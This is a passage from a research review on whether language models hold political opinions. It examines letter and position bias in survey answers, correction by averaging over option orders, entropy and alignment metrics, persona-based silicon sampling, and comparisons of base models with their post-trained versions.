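There is good evidence that base models have trouble with lettered answers. Tjuatja and colleagues asked for a letter in the prompt, yet they had to sample about 7,000 single tokens, on average, from the base version of Llama 2 7B to collect 50 valid letters. It took about 2,200 for the 70B base model and about 200 for its chat version. A first-token reading of the 7B model would therefore use only roughly 1% of its predictions. The switch from A to I is further evidence, since a letter that gains probability because it often starts a sentence is hardly working as the name of an option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models are the most biased because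 only larger ones can answer lettered questions.

If a model answers a knowledge benchmark question correctly but gets it wrong when the correct answer is moved to another letter, it can have some knowledge of the answer and still be biased by the letters. Presumably, it can also have a preference on a survey question and still show this bias.

But the format can't fully explain the bias, which persists in large and instruction-tuned models that can answer lettered questions. Even within a single model on a single benchmark, where the format is the same throughout, answers change mostly when two options are nearly tied. If survey questions work the same way, a model that handles the letters well but still changes its answer probably has only a weak preference between the options. The test with neutral letters also suggests weak preferences, because answers followed position, and a strong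 preference for the content should have prevented that.

A researcher could test whether a base model's trouble lies with the opinion questions or with the lettered options by mixing factual questions into the survey, in the same format and with the same shuffling. If the model keeps choosing the correct answer when its letter changes but does not keep choosing "Support", the trouble lies with the opinion questions. Fine-tuning can also remove the format problem, but less cleanly. Liu and colleagues taught their models to answer with a number by training them on opinion questions with answers attached, so the later answers reflect that training as well as any tendencies of the base model. Liu and colleagues included Llama 3.1 8B in their study with numbered options, while Ok and colleagues tested it on knowledge questions with lettered options.

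## What remains after correcting for order and labels

The adjusted response is the average of a model's answers over every order of the options. Averaging should cancel the model's bias toward particular letters, so any remaining preference must come from the content of the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found very little remaining preference in the base models they tested.

### Normalised entropy

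Their measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers is normalised entropy. For a question with k options, which receive probabilities p₁ to pₖ, it is

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

A model that always picks the same option scores 0. An even split scores 1 for any number of options k, because the sum then reaches its maximum, ln k. For the 50/30/15/5 split in the rent example, the four terms are 0.347, 0.361, 0.285 and 0.150. They add up to 1.142, and dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives 0.82.

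The scale is compressed at the top, as the values for a two-option question show:

| Split | 50/50 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 80/20 | 90/10 | 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0 |

A value near 1 rules out a strong preference but not a weak one. A model that favoured one answer by 60 to 40 on every question would look almost uniform.

### The census questions before and after correction

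Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first asked the 25 census questions with the options in their usual order. Of these questions, Americans divide almost evenly on a person's sex, less evenly on whether the person has health insurance, and hardly at all on whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, to which most answer "no". The base models' answers had about the same entropy on all three. On every question, entropy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, and the larger models often reached an even split.

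The trend with size disappeared when the researchers averaged over the orders. Base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on almost every question, while the entropy of the census answers still varied widely. The researchers conclude that the earlier differences between base models came mostly from biases such as the preference for A, rather than from the content of the questions.

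An even split is harder to explain as a sensible forecast on the birth question than on the other two. Most people did not give birth last year, and a model's training text should reflect that, so its prediction should lean heavily towards "no". If the model still splits evenly, the lettered format is probably failing to bring out something it has learned. In that case, an even split on a policy question in the same format is weak evidence that the model has no leaning on the policy.

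The adjusted responses of post-trained models varied more from question to question, though they were generally still more even than the census answers. The extra variation did not consistently bring them closer to real Americans' answers. The researchers measured the distance from each model's adjusted responses to the national census answers, to each state's answers, and to an even split. Every model was closest to the even split. Post-training clearly reduced the distance to the census only in models above about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

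### Two ways to reach an even average

An even average is hard to interpret. For example, three hypothetical models are asked whether they support a policy, and the option listed first is always labelled A.

| Model | "Support" when listed first | "Support" when listed second | Entropy within each order | Average for "Support" | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
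| Splits evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Prefers "Support" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The first two models have the same adjusted response, but one always answers A whatever the content, so its average doesn't show which answer it would favour in another format. The other could have favoured an answer in either order, but it split evenly in both.

Comparing the entropy before and after correction separates the model's uncertainty within each order from changes in its answers between orders. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the difference grows as the answers change more from one order to the next. In the earlier example of a policy question, the model gave "Support" a probability of 0.85 in one order and 0.30 in the other. The entropies within the two orders are 0.61 and 0.88, which average about 0.75, while the entropy of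 the averaged answer is 0.98. Reordering accounts for the difference of about 0.24.

Applied to the census results, this suggests that models of different sizes had even averages for different reasons. The small models had low entropy before correction because they almost always gave the same letter. Averaging over answer orders spreads that letter evenly across the answers, and this would happen on any question where the letter decided the answer, including "What is two plus two?" The small models' even averages are therefore not evidence for or against their having opinions.

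The largest base models were already close to an even split before any correction. This is more informative than an even split that appears only after correction, because it means the models spread their probability over the answers within a single order. This suggests they have no strong preference, though a 60/40 leaning would be hard to detect. Small influences from the answer letters can also sway a model that is almost evenly split, as Ok and colleagues found on knowledge questions.

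Low entropy is also ambiguous. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a post-trained model answered 20 OpinionQA questions as five personas, 50 times per question and persona. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, and its normalised entropy averaged only 0.09. Such consistency can reflect a preference for the answer itself or for the letter in front of it, and the options must be reordered to distinguish the two.

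### Why an even responder seems to favour some groups

A model that splits its answers evenly still gets different alignment scores with different groups. On a two-option question, the Wasserstein distance is simply the difference between the two shares of one option, so the OpinionQA score of an even responder is

alignment = 1 − |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of the group that chose the option. A group split 55/45 scores 0.95 and a group split 80/20 scores 0.70. Neither the topic nor the side that the majority takes appears in the formula.

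In a hypothetical survey question, 80% of Democrats support a policy, 20% of Republicans do, and moderates are split 55/45. A responder that picks each option equally often scores 0.70 with both parties, even though they disagree, and 0.95 with moderates. Over a whole survey, it will look like a moderate only because moderates are the most divided group. With more answer options, the score still depends only on how far the group's answers are from an even split.

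Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on opinion surveys, using the Pew questions from OpinionQA and the Global Attitudes and World Values questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with each dataset's original alignment score. In both, the models better matched groups whose answers were spread more evenly across the options. The relationship was roughly linear, especially after correction, and held for both the 60 American groups and the national populations.

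The base models' tendency to answer almost evenly across the options also fits most of the demographic pattern in their OpinionQA scores. In the Pew data, the groups that those models matched best were people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. Their answers are the closest to an even split among the income, ideology and religion groups. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom every model represented poorly, have the answers furthest from an even split among the age and marital-status groups. The evenness of the groups' answers therefore explains why base models share these tendencies, regardless of who wrote the training text. Santurkar and colleagues had instead suggested that the models learned from similar pools of internet writers.

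Base models could still have a weak leaning even if their similarity to a group correlates with how evenly that group's answers are split. Questions on which two groups are equally divided but in opposite directions, such as 70/30 and 30/70, could help reveal it. A model that answers evenly must score the same with both groups, so any consistent difference would have to come from something other than evenness.

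Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after preference tuning "could be an artifact of systematic biases", but their evidence for this is weaker. Before correction, three post-trained models (Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models) did not follow the evenness pattern on the Pew questions, so something else was affecting which groups they matched. They also left out OpenAI's models, the ones that had shown the shift, when they reran the opinion surveys.

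### OpinionQA's reordering check

Santurkar and colleagues had already reordered the options for those models. For each question they drew one random order, used it for all nine models, and repeated their analysis. Each model saw each question in only one order, so the results are not adjusted responses. Over the whole survey, however, the letter A labels all kinds of answers, so Pew's usual ordering can no longer make a model that prefers A answer like a particular group.

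The table gives the alignment scores by political ideology for the base model ada and the preference-tuned text-davinci-003.

| Model and order | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada, usual order | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| ada, random order | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.779 |
| text-davinci-003, usual order | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |
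| text-davinci-003, random order | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.708 | 0.703 |

All the scores in the table fell a little, but the ranking of the groups did not change for either model. Santurkar and colleagues suspect the scores fell partly because Pew's respondents saw the options in a meaningful order, which will have affected the human answers too.

The check shows that ada's closeness to moderates does not depend on Pew's ordering, but it does not show that ada has opinions. A model that splits its answers evenly gives the same answers in any order, so its ranking of the groups would stay the same after reordering even if it had no opinions.

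The check is much more informative for text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. If the model had chosen that option by its letter, a random order would have scattered its choices among the answers. Its expected score on two-option questions would be 0.5 with every group. On questions with four ordered options, it would be 0.67 with people who choose a middle answer and 0.5 with people who choose an end. That should, if anything, help moderates. Instead, the model stayed closest to liberals, and their lead over the very conservative grew from 0.060 to 0.069. The lead of people earning $100,000 or more over those earning under $30,000 also grew slightly, from 0.016 to 0.018.

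Letter bias therefore seems a poor explanation of the liberal tilt in text-davinci-003. An even spread of answers does not explain it either, since that would match moderates most closely. Preference tuning may have caused the tilt, but testing this requires comparing a base model with a post-trained model built from the same weights.

### Facts about a person and opinions

A more basic limitation of the main experiment is that census questions cover facts about a person rather than opinions. When the prompt asks for "this person's sex" without describing anyone, an even split between male and female is a good forecast, but we can't infer from it how the model would answer a question on gun laws.

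The reruns on opinion surveys address much of this objection, because every model's answers were also closer to an even split there than to those of any of the American groups or national populations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried eight other ways of presenting the census questions. Some named the survey, some asked the model to answer as a member of a US household, and others addressed it as "you" or set the question in an interview. The findings held for all the models with public weights.

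Another objection is that a question asked on its own gives the model no respondent to portray. The researchers therefore also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, with a summary of the previous answers in each prompt. They generated 100,000 questionnaires from each model except GPT-4, which they limited to 500 because of the cost. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the generated questionnaires from real census records, and it was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without randomised answer orders. Including earlier answers in the prompt did not make any model's respondents resemble real ones, although a model that picks its first answers by their letters will also base its later answers on an odd respondent.

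All of these experiments included the answer options in the prompt and took the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so they cannot show what a base model would write without a list of options.

### Newer base models

The largest base models in the study were GPT-3 and models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, so its results may not hold for newer models. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which tests 61 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, still cites as background the finding that correction moves answers towards a uniform distribution.

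*SimBench* is the closest thing to a large-scale update. It takes base models' answers from their first-token probabilities and scores how much closer they are to people's answers than an even split is. It measures this with total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If people are split 80/20 and a model 65/35, the model is 0.15 away from them and an even split is 0.30 away. The model is half as far away as the even split, so it scores 50. A score of 0 means the model did no better than an even split, and 100 is a perfect match.

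| Base model | *SimBench* score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −16.2 |

The best of these models, OLMo 2 32B, matched the human answers only slightly better than an even split across the options did. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.283, compared with 0.348 for the even split. The models' poor match is unlikely to come from trouble producing an answer letter, since even Qwen2.5 0.5B put up to 98% of its probability on the available options.

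The base models were also more accurate on questions that divided people, as they would be if they spread their answers evenly across the options. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and between datasets, going from a unanimous human answer to an evenly divided one reduced the models' distance from people by about 0.25. For a model that always spread its answers evenly, the distance on a two-option question would fall by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. The newer base models therefore look less uniform than such a model, but they still make similar errors.

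The positive scores in *SimBench* do not show that opinions remain after correcting for order and labels. The benchmark describes the target group in the prompt and covers economic choices and moral dilemmas as well as surveys. The paper does not describe averaging over answer orders, so a model could gain a few points because the letters it picks most often happen to mark popular answers.

Results for the Qwen3 base models suggest that position bias can still distort survey answers from newer models. Grief-Albert and colleagues used the first token to read the answers of base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model matched Americans' answers best, while the 14-billion-parameter model's error rose to about that of an even split across the answer options. The researchers suspect that the larger model has a stronger position bias. Failure to name an option does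 not explain the error, because they chose the prompt, which ends in "My choice is Letter:", to put as much probability as possible on valid answers.

In the main experiment, the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, and another model sorted those answers into Pew's categories. The table shows the models' average distance from the American public on 59 economic questions when the prompt gave no hint about who was speaking.

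| Source of answers | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.237 | 0.398 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 0.236 | 0.386 |
| Olmo 3 32B base | 0.253 | 0.389 |
| Even split | 0.251 | 0.547 |

On total variation distance, which treats all wrong options alike, the models were about as far from the public as an even split. On Wasserstein distance, which penalises near misses less, they were clearly closer than an even split. So the free-text answers were not uniform, and they tended to fall near the answers people gave even when the exact shares were wrong. A preference for the letter A could not explain this advantage, because the questions had no lettered options, but a tendency to give middling answers could explain some of it, even if the model did not follow the content of each question.

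## Studies that interview base models in free text or as a given respondent

Researchers can also present a poll question as part of an interview, let the model continue the text, and then sort its answer into the survey's categories. This avoids the biases caused by option letters and their order. Other studies keep the answer options but put a respondent's life story or partly completed questionnaire in the prompt, so that the model answers as that respondent.

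### First tokens and written answers

Some of the clearest evidence against relying on option letters comes from assistants. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. They recorded which option letter had the highest first-token probability, then let the model write out its answer. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled responses to match the written answers to the options, and it was 99% accurate.

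The answer letter with the highest probability often didn't match the written answer. The mismatch was as high as 66.2% for the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat and fell to 13.3% for the 70B version. An assistant may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and in those cases the probabilities of A, B and C at the start of its response do little to predict what it will write. Refusals explained much but not all of the mismatch.

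Sample questions in the prompt also skewed the first-token readings. When the prompt included a dummy question with the answer "C", the first-token reading of the 70B model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the order of the options changed. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, since a model that declines under every ordering counts as consistent, and the 7B model declined about half the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) tested other changes to the questions and again found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers already agreed.

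These mismatch rates do not carry over to base models, which have no training in polite openings or refusals. The bigger problem with base models is that a letter may not work as a label for an option. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid letters by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text. They subtract each option's average log probability after a neutral prompt, so that common phrases don't score higher merely because they are common. They tested this on copies of a small Qwen3 model, which they had trained further by plain next-token prediction. On four-option control questions, which tested knowledge rather than opinions, the copies scored 70% to 72% when the researchers compared the options' text, but only about 25%, the chance level, when they compared the letters.

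### Interviews with matched pairs

Grief-Albert and colleagues used open-response reading to compare the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They took 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and asked each one under seven conditions. One condition gave no information about the respondent, and the others specified a Democrat, a Republican, someone very liberal, someone very conservative, a Protestant or someone with an upper income.

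The researchers prompted each base model with text formatted as an interview transcript. The interviewer asks a question, such as "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", and the text stops where the participant's reply should begin. To specify a group, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the participant says, for instance, "I am a Democrat." They told the post-trained models to simulate a survey participant, and raised the randomness of those models' sampling to encourage variety. Each model produced 100 answers per question in each condition.

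The judge, as the researchers call the model that sorted the answers, could use 79% to 87% of the base models' answers on average. A member of the research team classified 200 answers independently and agreed with the judge on 74% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. Among answers that both the judge and the human assigned to an option, agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.72. That is good enough for comparing models whose errors differ widely, but the judge and the human still disagreed on about one in five of these answers, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

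The table gives the average distance from the human answers over the seven conditions, for these interviews (emulation) and for percentages the models produced directly (estimation). TVD is total variation distance, and lower is better on both measures.

| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
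| Qwen3 14B post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, every base model was closer to the human answers than its post-trained version in all seven conditions, on both Wasserstein distance and total variation. The base models were also closer to the human answers than an even split was in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation.

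The 11 wins on total variation are unevenly distributed across groups. All three base models beat an even split for Democrats and for the very liberal, but none did for Republicans or the very conservative. The models' errors were only slightly larger for the two conservative groups. The main difference is that an even split was further from the liberal groups' answers (a distance of about 0.33) than from the conservative groups' answers (about 0.24). The number of wins therefore depends heavily on how evenly each group's answers are divided.

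### Differences between groups

A model could match every group moderately well by giving the same answers for all of them. To test for this, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of the six groups, both in the human data and in the model's answers, and compared the two rankings of the 15 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones. So the base models' answers tended to differ most between the groups that differ most in the human data.

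The distances between groups were about 70% as large in the base models' answers as in the human ones, and about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. The 70% is probably too high. If a model ignored the group label and split its answers evenly over four options, two samples of 80 usable answers would still differ by a total variation distance of about 0.11 by chance. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this, because a distance is never negative. Chance differences alone would not put the pairs in the right order, so the correlation is better evidence that the label matters than the size of the differences. But the 15 pairs come from only six groups, so they are far from 15 independent observations.

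The researchers argue that earlier studies disagreed about simulated opinion partly because they confused emulation with estimation. A model may be able to estimate that 40% of a group would choose an answer without giving that answer in 40% of its interviews. The post-trained models' interviews failed largely because their replies were so similar.

Qwen3 14B base and Olmo 3 32B base could also estimate public opinion by completing a list of percentages, and on total variation these estimates were closer to the public than their interviews were. The post-trained 32B model's percentages were closer than both those estimates and any base model's interviews. The prompts also differed in the comparison that showed the base models' advantage in emulation. Post-trained models were asked for "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which invites the most typical reply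 every time.

### Giving the model a respondent's background

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) interviewed GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, as particular people. They proposed that such a model contains many biases, which can include biases both towards and against the same group, and that the right context can bring out each one. They wrote a short first-person background for each real participant in several US surveys, covering details such as ideology, party, race, gender and age, and had the model continue it.

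They called the method silicon sampling. It is meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. If V is a vote or an opinion and B is a respondent's background, the share of the population that holds V is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The model supplies P(V | B), and a representative survey supplies P(B). Suppose a model predicts that 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and that three-quarters of the relevant training text came from Democrats. With no background in the prompt, the model might put support at 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%. In a population with equal numbers of each party, the same two predictions give 55%. Silicon sampling corrects the mixture of respondents, but it can't correct a wrong prediction for either party.

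In one test, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words that a given respondent might use to describe Democrats or Republicans. They showed these lists and lists written by people to 2,873 evaluators, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. This shows that GPT-3's lists were plausible, but not that they used each word as often as real partisans do.

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, replaced these brief descriptions with life stories. They gave base models the open-ended prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies. They then asked each simulated person for demographic details, matched them to real Pew respondents, and put the matching story before the survey questions. They chose base models because instruction-tuned ones gave short, evasive life stories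 and had opinions skewed towards certain groups, such as liberals.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between Llama 3 70B's answers and the human answers on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. The last row is the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which is about the best any method could achieve.

| Background in the prompt | Biomedical and food issues | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
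|---|---|---|---|
| List of traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Best-matching life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Life stories gave the best results in all three surveys, but most of the gap remained. On the biomedical survey, pairing respondents with random stories raised the distance to 0.270, which is worse than using no story, so the stories had some influence on the answers. The models still chose from lettered options, so the letters and order of the options, as well as the stories, may have affected these distances. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) later used base models to write longer stories in the form of interviews, and another model to check them for consistency.

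Much current work on silicon sampling uses assistants rather than base models. For example, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of generating samples with GPT 5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning on surveys

Fine-tuning a base model on survey results teaches it something new, while a description in the prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared the two approaches in four base models, using 22 American groups. They fine-tuned each model on those groups' answer distributions for 3,229 Pew questions, then tested it on OpinionQA questions outside the training set.

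| Base model | Prompt with group label, Wasserstein distance | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

An even split had a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of people had a distance of 0.031. With only a prompt, Llama 2 7B did barely better than an even split, and Llama 3 70B did clearly better. Both models' results come from the most successful of three simple ways of stating the group. When the prompt told Llama 3 70B to answer as if it belonged to the group, its distance rose to 0.209, worse than an even split.

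Suh and colleagues also tested whether the label guided the model's answers. People disagree more the further apart they are in education, so the model's answers as a postgraduate should be closest to those of real postgraduates and further from those of people who left school early. Llama 2 7B showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, when it appeared even for four education levels that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

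The fine-tuned model may have succeeded on unseen groups because fine-tuning helped it use associations it had learned in pretraining, or because it interpolated between the two education levels it had seen. Its answers do not measure the base model, because the training supplied real survey results. The failure before fine-tuning is also inconclusive, since Llama 2 7B is a small, old model and the test relied on option letters.

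### Continuing a real questionnaire

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) put a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt instead of a description of the respondent. They used a 2023 questionnaire completed by 192 politicians who went on to win seats in the Swiss parliament. Each prompt contained 60 policy questions with one politician's "yes" or "no" answers, followed by one of seven statements about values. They then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

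Without the 60 answers in the prompt, neither "yes" nor "no" was usually among a base model's ten most likely continuations. With them, the Llama 3.1 base models gave usable predictions, but the base version of OLMo 7B, an older relative of Olmo 3, predicted "no" all 1,222 times, across seven statements and up to 192 politicians per statement. OLMo did not do this when the questionnaire was shorter, so the long prompt is a more likely cause than disagreement with all seven statements.

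The Llama base models gave both answers. The 8B model gave "yes" an average probability of 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. The 70B model averaged 55.2% with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, so its predictions were usually close to an even split. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's more probable answer matched the politician's. The second column gives the score for always predicting the majority's answer.

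| Statement about | Majority answer | 8B base | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 52.3 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| The environment | 52.0 | 81.4 | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| The free market | 62.0 | 39.7 | 60.9 | 95.5 |
| Digitalisation | 88.9 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| State security | 54.6 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 71.9 |
| Punishing criminals | 51.1 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 83.9 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 70.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 70.1 |

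Politicians were almost evenly divided on whether punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, so a model that ignored their earlier answers would be right about half the time. The base models were right less than a quarter of the time, so their predictions depended on the earlier answers, but in the wrong direction.

A tendency to repeat earlier answers could explain this. If left-wing politicians said "yes" more often in the questionnaire, or to its last few questions, models that tended to repeat "yes" would do well on statements that the left supports, such as redistribution, and badly on those that the right supports, such as tougher punishment. Haller and colleagues did find that the last answer before the target statement strongly influenced the models' answers. The post-trained 70B model did not have this problem, which suggests that it used the content of the answers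 and not just the pattern of "yes" and "no".

The base models still gave stable answers when the researchers paraphrased the statements. Across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the gap between the predicted and actual shares of "yes" varied by 4 to 5 points for the Llama base models, compared with 14 to 16 for their post-trained versions. The base models were almost as stable when the researchers replaced the politicians' answers with random ones. OLMo, which always said "no", was the most stable. Stable answers across paraphrases are therefore weak evidence of an opinion when the prompt has established a pattern of answers.

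### When base models give no usable answer

Base models may also not answer at all. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four surveys on five base models and six instruction-tuned models. The surveys asked the models to rate short descriptions, for example by how likely they were to hire an applicant or whether a worker's wage was fair. Although the prompt for base models ended with "My response number is", between 6.7% and 77.4% of their answers were invalid, depending on the model and the survey. For instruction-tuned models, the share never exceeded 13.7%. Many of the invalid answers drifted into other text or listed several options.

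The highest rate of valid answers, 77.4%, came from the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the hiring survey. The missing 22.6% could skew the results if the model was more likely to give a clear number for some ratings than for others. The valid answers also varied widely when the researchers repeated a question, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the base models' results.

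However, the design varies details of the applicant while keeping the rating scale the same, so a preference for a particular number can't by itself create a difference between applicants. A college degree raised ratings from humans by 1.09 points on the five-point hiring scale. It raised ratings from the two Qwen3 base models by 0.75 and 0.73 points, and had almost no effect on the other three base models. So at least some base models respond to the content of a survey question, though they may simply have learned that employers prefer graduates.

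### Predicting opinions and having them

Successful interviews also need to be interpreted cautiously. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 listed "Socialist" and "Atheist" among its words for Democrats when given a description of a conservative Republican, and "Racist" and "Misogynist" among its words for Republicans when given a description of a very liberal Democrat. The lists are evidence that GPT-3 had learned how each side talks about the other, not that it was itself hostile to both.

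A model can predict how each group answers without having an opinion of its own. Even if it predicts every group correctly, it will lean one way when the prompt names no group, because it has to assume some mixture of speakers. In the silicon sampling example, the 72.5% support comes entirely from what Democrats and Republicans think and how much text each group writes.

Knowing how respondents would answer doesn't rule out having an opinion either, since people with firm views can often predict what their opponents will say. A model's own leaning could appear as errors in the same direction whoever the respondent is. Haller and colleagues' bias score, the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said "yes", comes close to measuring this. For Llama 3.1 70B base, the two largest scores were −23.5 points on the benefits of digitalisation and +21.0 on stay-at-home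 parenting. But politicians were also most one-sided on these two statements. About 89% and 30% said "yes", while the model's average predictions were about 65% and 51%. A model whose predictions stay near 50% would make both errors whatever the statements were about.

The base models' slightly larger errors for conservative groups in the interviews are also ambiguous, because they could come from a left-wing leaning, a shortage of conservative voices in the training text, or an inaccurate representation of those groups' views on economics. Total variation and Wasserstein distance measure only the size of an error, so testing for a leaning would require checking whether the answers for every group are off in the same political direction.

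## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

If a model's political leaning comes from post-training, its base model should not show that leaning. Researchers check this with a matched pair, which is a base model and the post-trained model built from its weights.

### What a matched pair isolates

A base model and its post-trained version have the same size, architecture and pretraining data, so any difference in their survey answers must come from later training or from the way each model handles the prompt. The leftward shift from ada to text-davinci-003 in OpinionQA is harder to attribute, because text-davinci-003 is not a post-trained version of ada.

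The effect of the prompt is difficult to remove from the comparison. Only the post-trained model treats a bare question as a request, so the same text does not put both models in the same situation. The interview study of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 gave each version a prompt that suited it, which solves that problem but means that the prompts differ as well as the models.

A less visible problem is that a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, as Olmo 3 was during midtraining. Based on the token counts in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), midtraining supplied less than 2% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's training data, but it came after most of the training.

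A model can pass a leaning on to another model through text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to lean towards opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and had each copy answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller base models on those answers. In every combination of teachers, test and student model, the leanings of the two teachers' students differed in the same direction as the teachers' own. Synthetic mathematics in pretraining data might therefore pass on some of the political leaning of the assistant that wrote it, though pretraining would dilute the effect far more than this fine-tuning did.

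Contamination of this kind makes post-training look less important than it is. Suppose assistant-style text in midtraining moves a base model 1 point to the left on some scale, and post-training moves it 2 points further. Someone comparing the two models would attribute 2 points to post-training and 1 to pretraining, although assistant-style text produced all 3. A base model's left leaning could therefore come from contamination or from the rest of its training data. A base model with no leaning is easier to interpret, since contamination could produce this result only by cancelling an opposite leaning.

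### Three pairs on an election survey

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares three pairs of base and post-trained models on the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a survey of American voters with 60,000 respondents in each round used. The 2022 set has 46 two-choice questions on policies such as abortion, gun control and policing. The study's standard prompt asks a model to pretend to be a US voter and reply with one word, "Support" or "Oppose".

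To place the answers on one scale, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the single dimension that accounts for the most variation between respondents. In 2022, it accounted for 32% of that variation. Negative scores are Democratic and positive scores are Republican. Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 that year and strong Republicans about +4.2.

The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered the survey five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The researchers kept its most frequent answer to each question. The table shows how many points further left each tuned version scored than its base model.

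| Survey | Falcon 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES 2022 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| CES 2024 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

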